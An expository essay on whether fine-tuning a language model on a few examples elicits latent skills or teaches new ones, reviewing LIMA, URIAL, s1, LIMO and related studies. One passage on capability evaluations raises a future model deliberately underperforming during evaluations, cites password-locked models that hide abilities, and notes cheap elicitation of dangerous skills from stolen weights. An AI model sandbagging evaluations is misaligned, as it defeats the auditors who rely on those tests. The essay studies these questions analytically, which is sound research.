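# Small-sample fine-tuning: does it bring out a skill a language model already has, or teach a new one?

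## The question and the terms it needs

Small-sample fine-tuning means taking a language model already trained on an enormous body of text and training it a little further on a small set of examples, perhaps a thousand and sometimes fewer than ten. A model that failed at a task before fine-tuning can often do it afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether the examples bring out a skill the model already had, teach it a new one, or do some of both.

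Two imaginary models each score 5% on a set of algebra problems. After a developer trains the first on ten worked problems, it scores 80%. The second also reaches 80%, but only after training on a hundred thousand worked problems. This difference could not have been predicted from their initial scores. The results show only how much training each model needed. Any claim about what was in the models before training needs a further argument, including the natural interpretation that the first could already do algebra and wasn't doing it, while the second had to learn.

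*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on step-by-step solutions generated by another model, DeepSeek R1. Training on as few as 29 solutions led to substantial reasoning performance in the version with 32 billion parameters, while the versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion gained little or got worse. The large model may already have had a skill that the small ones lacked, or it may simply have learned faster.

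### Training vocabulary

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. In pretraining, a developer runs the model over a vast amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is called the base model. It continues text well but does not reliably answer questions, because a question on a web page may well be followed by another question.

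Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset. Most of the relevant experiments use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on demonstrations. Each demonstration pairs a prompt with a response for the model to imitate. In *LIMA*, for instance, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens of text, going over the set 15 times.

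Loss measures how badly a model predicts the right response. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, then the loss in bits is

$$\ell(x, y) = -\log_2 p(y \mid x).$$

The loss on a right answer is 3 bits if the model gives that answer a probability of one in eight, and 1 bit if the probability is one half. Training lowers the loss. Claude Shannon proved that the loss is also the length of the code needed to send the answer to someone who has a copy of the model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to measure learning. A lower loss does not guarantee a better score. The small Qwen models' loss on fresh examples fell while their reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

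A held-out test uses examples that the developer kept out of training, so a model cannot pass by memorising the answers. Zhou and colleagues tested on 300 such prompts and set aside another 50 for choosing which stage of the training run to keep.

Developers can fine-tune a model without changing its original weights by training an adapter, which is a small set of added weights. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoRA adapters come to less than 1% of a model's parameters.

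### Elicitation and teaching

Elicitation is training or prompting that makes a model use a skill it already has. Teaching is training that gives the model a skill or fact it did not have. A latent skill is one that a model has but that does not appear in its behaviour before fine-tuning.

All three definitions depend on the word "has", which Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) define informally in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. On their account, a model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. In their example of translating single words from French to English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English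 dictionary is not. It is therefore hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since there may always be a better prompt that nobody has found.

Greenblatt and colleagues restrict this definition to prompts, which excludes capabilities that only fine-tuning reveals. Extending it to fine-tuning raises the dictionary problem. Ten examples of translated words look like a request for translation, while a hundred thousand supply the vocabulary itself. There is no clear boundary between examples that indicate which skill to use and examples that teach it.

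This is one reason to treat elicitation and teaching as the ends of a range. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give another. A language model assigns some probability, however tiny, to nearly every string of text, so the question "could the base model have produced this?" almost always gets the answer yes. Li and Liu ask instead what the model can produce in practice, within a limited budget of sampling, search and training. They describe fine-tuning that stays close to the base model as reweighting: the new probability of a response is the old one times a factor. For a model that ends up matching its demonstrations exactly, the factor is

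$$\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $p_{\text{demo}}$ is how often the demonstrations give response $y$ and $p_0$ is the probability under the base model. If the demonstrations give a response half the time and the base model gives it once in 200 tries, training has to multiply its probability by 100. As $p_0$ falls towards zero the factor grows without limit, and it makes less and less sense to speak of strengthening something that was there. No fine-tuning program computes this factor; it describes the result.

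Li and Liu derive four regimes from this, ordered by how hard the response is for the base model to reach (they write "creation" where others write "teaching"). In the first, the base model already gives the response in ordinary sampling, and training makes it steadier. In the second, the response is rare enough that a single try misses it, but many tries will include it. In the third, success depends on a chain of improbable intermediate steps that ordinary sampling does not complete, so reaching the response takes search, tools, or feedback on the steps. In the fourth, the base model has no practical route to the response, and training needs new information. Where a skill falls depends on the base model, the sampling method and the budget, and you cannot tell from a rise in score alone which regime produced it. Li and Liu offer the scheme as a diagnostic idea and do not claim a unique way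 to measure it.

One dataset can also teach one skill and elicit another. If a model can do algebra but has never seen a certain notation, fine-tuning has to teach the notation and elicit the algebra, and the model's final score combines both effects.

### The inference from few examples

The usual argument from small-sample fine-tuning to a latent skill has three premises:

1. A few examples carry little information.
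2. After training on them, the model succeeds far beyond those examples.
3. Whatever this success takes, and the examples did not supply, was already in the model.

So the fine-tuning elicited the skill and did not teach it.

Some invented but plausible numbers illustrate why this idea is appealing. Suppose that each of the ten worked algebra problems has a solution of 300 tokens, and that the model's loss averages one bit per token. The ten solutions then carry about 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes, which is less than three text messages can hold. A hundred thousand solutions at the same rate carry nearly four megabytes. It is hard to believe that anyone could write down how to do algebra in 375 bytes, but that could easily be enough to indicate that the task calls for algebra, since picking one existing skill out of 1,024 takes only ten bits. Donoway and colleagues give the simple example of "What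 is 2 + 2?", which might call for "4", "a simple addition problem", or "2 × 2". A single demonstration may settle which.

Zhou and colleagues stated the conclusion more generally as the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that later training mainly selects a format and style. They reasoned that if the hypothesis is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model. The inference above goes in the opposite direction, from the success of a small set to the hypothesis. That is sound only if nothing else would have made a small set suffice, which is why the argument needs premise 3.

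People have also reached the same conclusion from evidence other than the number of training examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues list three observations that researchers have taken as signs of it: a model can be adapted with little data, by changing few of its parameters, or sometimes with a well-designed prompt and no training. In their reading, all three give the impression that most of the information the task requires was already in the pretrained model.

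Premise 2 concerns how far beyond its examples a tuned model succeeds, and on what kinds of task. Experiments that tune chat models on a thousand examples, or mathematics models on about a thousand worked solutions, test this premise. Experiments that train models on wrong answers or corrupted reasoning test premise 1. If a model improves nearly as much from wrong solutions as from right ones, then correct mathematics cannot be the main thing the examples supplied.

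Premise 3 is harder to test because it concerns the state of the model before fine-tuning, which nobody knows for an ordinary model. Researchers have two ways around this. They can train a model on facts it does not produce under any of their test prompts, and observe what happens when it is taught something new. Or they can deliberately hide a skill in a model, so they know it is there, and count how many demonstrations it takes to bring the skill back. Premise 3 also faces an objection in principle, that a model might lack a skill but assemble it very quickly from parts it already has.

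### What depends on the answer

Companies and governments increasingly rely on tests of what AI systems can do, especially dangerous things. A failed test is reassuring only if the model failed because it lacked the ability. METR (2024), an organisation that runs such tests, published guidelines that divide failures mainly into spurious and real ones. A failure is spurious if the model refuses on ethical grounds, gives up with most of its budget unused, or submits an answer without checking it. It is real if the model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept or cannot use something it read earlier. One sign of a spurious failure is that a relatively small amount of training data would fix it, and another is that the fix carries over to nearly all other tasks. The evaluator may fix a spurious failure and run the task again, or just count the run as a success. Real failures that remain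 at test time still count as failures.

Here the inference from few examples has become a scoring rule. If a few demonstrations repair a failure, the evaluator concludes that the model may have been able to do the task but not disposed to. METR said that it had not tested these categories by experiment and that its advice amounted to reasoned guesses. One of the categories also fits poorly with the inference. METR counts some failures from missing knowledge as spurious, such as not knowing today's date, because a line in the prompt fixes them. But the date was not in the model, so by the definitions above, training the model on it would be teaching, even though it would take very little training. An easy repair therefore doesn't show that the model already had what it needed, even if the two usually go together.

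A model can also fail to show a skill it has without anyone intending it. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Greenblatt and colleagues worry more about deliberate cases. A company might hide its model's abilities from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions, or a future model might underperform during evaluations of its own accord. An auditor who suspects this needs to know whether ten demonstrations uncovered a skill or created one, because the earlier failure was misleading only if the model already had the skill.

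The question also matters for misuse. Donoway and colleagues point out that if a dangerous skill is latent, someone with little data and modest resources may be able to bring it out, whereas a skill that has to be taught presents a higher and more predictable barrier. *Bits That Count* (2026) likewise distinguishes a model that already "knows" how to do something dangerous from one that truly lacks the capability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note that people have sometimes drawn latent capabilities out of models long after release. For this reason METR (2024) recommends, in its example evaluation protocol, a safety margin for what later training might unlock, including training by outsiders who have stolen the weights.

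For misuse, though, the small number of examples is alarming in itself. Someone who steals a model and needs only ten demonstrations to get a skill from it is equally dangerous whether the demonstrations elicit the skill or teach it unusually fast. The distinction matters more when an evaluator has to explain why a model failed, or to predict from one skill how much training others will need.

### Five proposed measures

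"A few examples" is a loose phrase. Researchers have proposed five quantities that could take its place:

- Examples: the number of demonstrations a model needs to reach a given score.
- Trained parameters: the number of weights that must change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from 2025, reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.
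- Bits: the excess description length of Donoway and colleagues, which is the bits needed to encode the training answers as the model learns, minus the bits the final model would need for as many new answers.
- Program length: the task complexity of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, which is the length of the shortest program that reaches a stated score, here with the model's weights available to it.
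- Compute: the computation spent on fine-tuning, divided by the computation spent on pretraining.

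## A thousand examples and the superficial alignment hypothesis

LIMA ("less is more for alignment"), a 2023 experiment by Zhou and colleagues, did much to popularize the idea that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model already has. Alignment here means only getting a base model to behave like a helpful assistant. Developers at the time often did this with very large sets of demonstrations, sometimes millions. Many then added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 demonstrations and no reinforcement learning.

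### The LIMA experiment

The base model was Meta's LLaMA with 65 billion parameters. For the demonstrations, Zhou and colleagues took 400 questions with their answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, along with 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces from a Reddit forum for creative writing. Another 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks such as summarising and paraphrasing. They wrote the remaining 200 themselves.

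Zhou and colleagues selected all of their examples carefully. They kept only highly rated Stack Exchange answers of between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, and excluded any written in the first person. The answers they wrote themselves usually acknowledged the question before answering it. As a result, the responses were similar in style, though the prompts covered a wide range of subjects. They say the main limitation of their approach is the effort needed to build such a set.

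To test LIMA, they showed crowd workers its response to a prompt alongside another model's and asked which was better, or whether neither was. Over 300 prompts, the workers rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The 43% includes ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4 in the other 57%. These systems date from April 2023, so the percentages are now only of historical interest. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is more useful for the hypothesis. The workers tended to prefer LIMA, although Alpaca had the same base model and was trained on 52,000 demonstrations.

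Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different training sets and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its responses from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Varied Stack Exchange questions worked better than wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something. But increasing the number of examples up to sixteenfold didn't help.

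The grading instructions weaken that last result as evidence that a small set is enough. Under them, a response needed a clear layout, such as headings, bullet points or numbered lists, to get the top grade, and was marked down to 5 if it lacked only good organisation. A flat line on this scale shows that ChatGPT stopped rating the responses as more helpful or better organised, but it can't show whether the model was getting more sums right.

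After training on 1,000 single exchanges, the 65-billion-parameter model could hold a conversation, but it failed on 15 of 42 turns. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and retrained from the base model, it failed on 1 of 46. In a separate trial, they added six examples with formatting requirements, such as a product page with set headings. The model could then write a structured marketing plan, although its training data contained none. Six examples can hardly have taught it what a marketing plan contains. This is good evidence of elicitation, but it rests on a few cases, and the researchers did the judging themselves.

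### What the hypothesis claims

The superficial alignment hypothesis, in its original wording, is that "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that "alignment teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue text in the style of a forum thread, an encyclopedia or an exam paper. On this account, alignment selects one of the styles the model can already produce, that of a helpful assistant.

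The superficial alignment hypothesis makes separate claims about knowledge, capabilities and format, and one could be true without the others. A model might get all its facts from pretraining and still learn to reason with them during fine-tuning. LIMA provides the most direct evidence about format, because crowd workers judged which response they liked. It provides indirect evidence about knowledge, since a thousand examples could not have contained the facts needed for 300 unrelated prompts. It provides much less evidence about capabilities, because nobody checked the responses against an answer key.

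Zhou and colleagues stated the corollary that a small set of examples could "sufficiently tune" a base model, but they did not define what would count as sufficient. Later disputes depend largely on how that is defined.

### Prompting without training

If alignment only selects a format, a good prompt might select it without any training. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how much tuned models differ from their base models, then tested this idea.

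Lin and colleagues had a tuned model answer a question, always taking its most probable token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer so far, then checked where the base model ranked the tuned model's next token. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Across three pairs of base and tuned models, they reported that 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three, which doesn't quite match the 7.8% implied by the Llama 2 pair's average. The tokens that changed were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", and the differences were largest near the start of the answer.

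These figures probably make the base model look closer to the tuned one than it is, because the base model never had to produce an answer from scratch, only to match the next token of one already begun. But the hypothesis would also predict close agreement, since a few opening words would be enough for the base model to continue correctly. A more serious problem is that counting tokens gives "However" the same weight as the digit that makes a sum right or wrong.

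For the prompting test, Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens called URIAL. It contains general instructions and three worked examples: a question about renewable energy, a role-play about a detective, and a request for ways to torture a friend who stole money. The sample answer to the last is a refusal that includes advice. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then graded responses to 1,000 new prompts on a scale of 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety.

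With URIAL, the base model Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 4.74 with URIAL, and its chat version scored 4.67. The weaker 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 4.33 with URIAL, a little below its chat version's 4.47 but far above its own 2.90 with a bare template. Lin and colleagues found that the open models were weak at coding and mathematics with or without URIAL, and they don't recommend replacing tuning with prompting in every case.

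This is better evidence about latent skill than LIMA because no weights changed, so the improvement can't have come from training. The prompt also meets Greenblatt and colleagues' condition for a reasonable prompt, because an example about renewable energy does not supply the answers to a thousand other questions. The base models evidently already had much of the ability to answer like an assistant.

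In later tests, URIAL did not always come close to matching tuning. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested it on MT-Bench, an established set of questions with follow-ups that GPT-4 grades out of 10. With URIAL, the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 7.11, close to the tuned version's 7.20. But the base version of Llama 3 at the same size scored 6.40 against 8.74 for the tuned version, and base GPT-4 scored 6.50 against 8.99. Much of the gap came from the follow-up questions, for which URIAL has no examples. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, one model's score on follow-ups rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

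Other findings from the same work fit the idea that the prompt mainly conveys a way of answering. With the example answers but not their questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.83 on first turns, almost as much as with the full examples (6.95). With answers borrowed from unrelated kinds of question, it scored only 3.73. The settings for choosing tokens also mattered a lot, and poor settings accounted for some of what looked like a missing skill. When Zhao and colleagues had the base model Mistral 7B always choose the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition, it scored 6.61 with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

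Developers trained the tuned models on far more data than URIAL's three examples, often with RLHF. That training may have brought out existing skills that three examples can't, so the gap between URIAL and the tuned models does not show that tuning taught them something new. When Zhao and colleagues used the same good examples for prompting and for fine-tuning, the two methods did about equally well on first turns, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups.

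### When people prefer the wrong answer

All the evidence so far relies on people or models judging which response is better. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed how misleading those judgments can be. They fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations users had shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the resulting responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's own.

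On tests with right answers, however, Gudibande and colleagues found that the imitation models did no better than the base models in general knowledge, factual questions or programming, and sometimes did worse. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One imitation model's explanation of a machine-learning method was neatly bulleted but entirely wrong.

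Targeted data worked better. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20. Its score fell to 15 after training on the broad mix of conversations but rose to 27 after training on about 6,000 short questions and answers of a similar kind, not far below ChatGPT's 31. The test accepts only an exact match with a short answer, so both changes may partly reflect whether the training encouraged short answers, rather than a change in what the model knew.

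This work supports the superficial alignment hypothesis at least as much as it undermines it, though people sometimes cite it as evidence against the hypothesis. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that pretraining is the main source of a model's capabilities and that fine-tuning helps the model extract what it knows. However, their results suggest that preference ratings like LIMA's are weak evidence about capabilities, because crowd workers rated responses highly even when the model had copied the style of a good answer without its substance.

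Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, compared preference and accuracy directly. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a particular task, either GSM8K, which consists of grade-school mathematics problems, or SubQA, which consists of questions that take two steps to answer (such as what government post was held by the actress who played a certain role). GPT-4o then chose between the responses, using the judging prompt from LIMA.

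| Test | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | GPT-4o preferred LIMA-tuned | GPT-4o preferred task-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Two-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong about 85% of the time. On two-step questions, its preferences agreed with accuracy. Preferences can therefore be a good guide to accuracy, but nobody can know whether they are for a given task without checking the answers.

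### Do more examples keep helping?

Raghavendra and colleagues split the hypothesis into three claims: that a model learns its knowledge entirely in pretraining, that later training is largely about style and adds no new capabilities, and that a small number of examples can saturate performance on a task. This version is stricter than the original. Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely" rather than "entirely", and said that a small set would tune a model sufficiently, which doesn't necessarily mean that more examples add nothing.

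To test the claim about saturation, Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples, starting at 100 and going up to the full training set. Besides mathematics and two-step questions, they covered programming and following detailed instructions. They fitted the scores to a power law,

$$P = a\,D^{1/b},$$

where $P$ is the score in per cent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model and task. A larger $b$ means that extra examples help less.

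For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66. The fitted curve gives about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after all 7,500. A tenfold increase in examples multiplies the score by $10^{1/7.66}$, or about 1.35. In programming, where $b$ is 23.43 for the same model, the same increase multiplies the score by only 1.10. Scores did not plateau within the range of the experiment, but the law can't hold indefinitely because no score can exceed 100%.

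Both sides can find support in this curve. The first 100 mathematics examples bring the model to 36%, the next 900 add about 12 points, and the 6,500 after that add about 14. Performance keeps rising, as Raghavendra and colleagues emphasise, but an example in the last batch adds on average about a sixth as much as one in the batch before.

A rising score isn't in itself a sign of teaching, either. To find out what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the mistakes of an untuned model and of versions tuned on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. Formatting mistakes mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling. This is the best evidence in their paper that more than style was changing. They also point out that total mistakes in mathematics track reasoning mistakes more closely ($r^2 = 0.98$) than formatting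 mistakes (0.93), but with only four versions of the model that difference means little. They accept that the models may either have improved their reasoning, which would be teaching, or learned to apply it effectively, which would be elicitation.

Their test of new knowledge is easier to interpret, at least in part. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends, and wrote two questions about each. One was a direct question about the event, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other needed a further step, such as naming that artist's father. After fine-tuning on the events and the direct questions, the base model answered 65% of the direct questions and 37% of the two-step ones. A model they had previously trained to answer two-step questions reached 81% and 55%.

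Fine-tuning clearly added some facts to both models. That contradicts the claim that knowledge comes entirely from pretraining, though Zhou and colleagues were describing what alignment usually does, and didn't say that fine-tuning can never add a fact. Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that prior training in reasoning helps a model absorb new knowledge, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Before seeing any of the events, the model trained on two-step questions already answered 27% of the test questions correctly, and the base model 12%. Fine-tuning on the events raised their scores by 28 and 25 percentage points, so most of the final gap between them existed before that fine-tuning.

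### Changing only the output layer

Another way to ask how much of alignment is superficial is to limit where training can make changes. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, allowed it to change only the last step of the computation. A language model's inner layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, $h$. The output layer, a grid of weights $W$, turns $h$ into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues left the inner layers of the base model alone and trained an adjustment $\Delta W$, so that the scores became

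$$(W + \Delta W)\,h.$$

They chose $\Delta W$ to bring the base model's token probabilities as close as possible to the tuned model's. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever this adjustment could reproduce, reasoning that the adjustment can restyle the output without changing how the model processes the text.

Adjusting only the output layer reproduced all of the chat version's measured improvement in safety. On a set of harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model had an unsafe response rate of 0.66. The rate was zero for the chat version and zero with only the output layer adjusted. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 0.80 to zero in both cases.

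Mathematics was different. On grade-school problems the smaller base model scored 3.7% and the chat version 23.0%, while the base model with an adjusted output layer scored 14.0%. The adjustment therefore recovered

$$\frac{14.0 - 3.7}{23.0 - 3.7} \approx 53\%$$

of the improvement. For the larger model the scores were 6.6%, 32.4% and 22.6%, which comes to 62%.

One of Chen and colleagues' examples, a problem about the cost of some pastries, suggests how restyling could help with arithmetic. The base model added three prices per dozen without multiplying by the number of dozens. With the adjusted output layer, it began with "To find the total cost" and worked out each item correctly, but then gave the sum of 204, 160 and 330 as 894. The chat version got the correct total, 694. Each token the model writes becomes part of the text it processes next, so a different opening can lead it to use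 arithmetic that it would otherwise have left unused. Lin and colleagues' method would count the remaining mistake, one wrong digit, as a single shifted token among dozens that agreed.

The recovered half of the improvement is good evidence of elicitation, because the inner layers were unchanged from pretraining. The other half is harder to classify. Chen and colleagues describe it as deeper knowledge involving reasoning and integrating context, but that doesn't show it is new. A skill could already be latent in the inner layers and still need changes there before the model uses it.

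How well a thousand examples tune a model evidently depends on the standard used. Chen and colleagues also tested URIAL and fine-tuning on the LIMA examples on the same models. URIAL lowered the smaller model's unsafe rate to 0.07, but LIMA fine-tuning raised it to 0.84, above that of the untuned model. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations refuse or partly refuse a request, so the set may mostly have made the model more likely to answer. With either method, the smaller model scored below 6% in mathematics.

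### Different meanings of "superficial"

By this point "superficial" had come to mean several things. Zhou and colleagues judged superficiality by whether a few examples were enough, Chen and colleagues by whether changes were confined to the output layer, and Raghavendra and colleagues by whether scores quickly stopped rising. Fine-tuning could meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. For instance, a few examples might set off changes throughout a model, and it might take thousands to perfect a change in the output layer alone. Vergara-Browne and colleagues later restated the hypothesis in terms of program length, partly to answer Raghavendra's and Chen's objections.

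Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the later training of the open OLMoE models, thinks the hypothesis is wrong as stated but right about something important. He explained his view in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 essay in his newsletter, Interconnects. Post-training covers everything done to a model after most of pretraining, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Lambert compares it to a Formula 1 season, in which a team arrives with a new chassis and engine, then improves the aerodynamics over the year, often gaining more than it did from the new car. Similarly, he argues, post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviour from a base model that stays largely the same. His team raised OLMoE's average evaluation score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged.

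Lambert objects to the hypothesis's use of the word "superficial" and to the lesson that a small dataset is enough. A few thousand examples can change a model's style and raise its scores on chat benchmarks, but those gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. He has the same reservation about LIMO, a later paper that makes a similar case for small sets of reasoning examples. He also points out that reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can lead a base model to write long chains of reasoning and do better on a wide range of reasoning tests. He regards this as elicitation, but not as superficial.

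The main argument against Lambert's view is that developers have improved mathematics models by fine-tuning on enormous datasets, in one case up to 14.3 million examples, which looks like teaching a new skill. Lambert replies that most of the gain comes early in the training. He adds that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now improves models much more than millions of demonstrations did. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because in reinforcement learning the model makes its own attempts at each problem and learns from the results, so a few thousand problems can involve far more training than a few thousand demonstrations.

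Lambert accepts, citing Raghavendra and colleagues, that post-training can teach new skills. He says the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new, and that it is often safer to assume the model has seen it in pretraining. That is reasonable advice for a developer deciding what data to collect, since Interconnects also presents elicitation as much more efficient than teaching a new skill. But it is a default assumption, and showing that it holds for a particular skill would still require an experiment.

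## Competition mathematics from about a thousand worked solutions

A thousand demonstrations can change how a model answers without making its answers more correct, so a good test of premise 2 needs problems with an answer key. In early 2025 two research groups each ran such a test by fine-tuning a model on a small set of worked solutions to competition mathematics problems. Both got a large jump in scores and concluded that the model already had most of what it needed.

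### Two small sets of hard problems

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Alibaba had already fine-tuned this model to follow instructions, so it isn't strictly a base model, and some of its mathematical skill could have come from that fine-tuning.

Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write its reasoning and a solution for each. After removing failed requests and badly formatted examples, they took 384 examples from sources they considered high-quality. For the rest, they dropped every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already answer, then sampled across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long reasoning, until they had 1,000 examples in total. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

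Ye and colleagues also filtered for difficulty. They discarded problems that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts and kept those that much stronger models often got wrong. They then ranked 2,125 problems by the quality of the best available solution and trained on the top 800. (The first version of their paper used 817.)

Both groups tested their models on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems from an invitational exam for strong American high-school students, and on MATH500, which has 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty.

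| Model | Worked solutions | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, measured by Ye and colleagues | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| LIMO | 800 | 63.3% | 95.6% |
| Untuned, measured by Muennighoff and colleagues | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% |

The two groups' AIME scores for the same untuned model differ by ten points, or about three problems. Muennighoff and colleagues found that scores could change noticeably between runs with identical settings, because a tiny numerical difference can change one token and then everything after it in a long solution. Differences of a few points on AIME therefore mean little, but gains of 23 and 47 points are too large to dismiss as noise.

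The researchers also raised s1's score without further training. When the model was about to stop reasoning, they blocked the marker that ends its reasoning and inserted "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry"; after "Wait", it reread the word and found the third. On AIME 2024, this raised s1's score from 50.0% to 56.7%. The gain is only two problems, but the model can't have learned how to solve them from the word "Wait".

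### When a few examples should be enough

The LIMO hypothesis of Ye and colleagues is that a small number of demonstrations can bring out complex reasoning if the model acquired the relevant knowledge in pretraining and the demonstrations show in detail how to use it, by breaking hard problems into explicit steps. On this view, the number of examples needed depends on how complete the knowledge is and how good the examples are, not inherently on how difficult the task is. They suggest that this could apply to any reasoning skill.

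Muennighoff and colleagues give a similar explanation. They think the trillions of tokens the model was pretrained on included large amounts of reasoning, and that fine-tuning "just activates" the ability to reason. They compare this to the superficial alignment hypothesis.

The LIMO hypothesis is hard to refute as it stands. If fine-tuning on a small set fails, you can always say that the model's knowledge was incomplete or that the demonstrations were poor. Testing it requires varying what the model learned in pretraining while keeping the demonstrations the same.

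### The same solutions on an older model

Ye and colleagues did roughly this when they fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture and number of parameters, on the same examples. Alibaba had improved the pretraining data for the newer model, especially in mathematics and code. The older model scored 9.2% on AIME 2024 and 65.2% on MATH500, compared with 63.3% and 95.6% for the newer one.

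Both models were trained on the same solutions, so the most obvious cause of the difference is what each had learned beforehand. If 800 solutions were enough to teach competition mathematics to a model that lacked it, the older model should have scored much higher than 9.2%.

However, these scores were measured after fine-tuning, and part of the 54-point gap on AIME existed before either model was trained on the 800 solutions. Even after fine-tuning, the older model scored below the untuned Qwen2.5 model's 16.5%. The two models also differed in both pretraining and instruction tuning, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. And a model that knows more mathematics might learn new mathematics faster. The experiment is strong evidence that success depends on the starting model, but weaker evidence that the starting model already had the full skill.

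The result also depends on model size. After training on the same 800 examples, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 2.5% on AIME 2024, and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 68.3%. This fits the earlier finding that 29 solutions helped a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model but not smaller Qwen models. Either the small models had learned less mathematics beforehand or they couldn't sustain a long argument, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

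### Mathematics late in pretraining

Developers often finish pretraining with a stage of higher-quality text, which may include a lot of worked mathematics. This stage could explain why the newer Qwen models respond so well. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which extra training on good mathematical text at this stage improved Llama models, both before and after reinforcement learning.

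If a model learned to solve competition problems from millions of worked solutions late in pretraining, then fine-tuning on another thousand brought out an existing skill. But the result would be less surprising, because the skill would have come from a very large number of similar examples and not from general reading.

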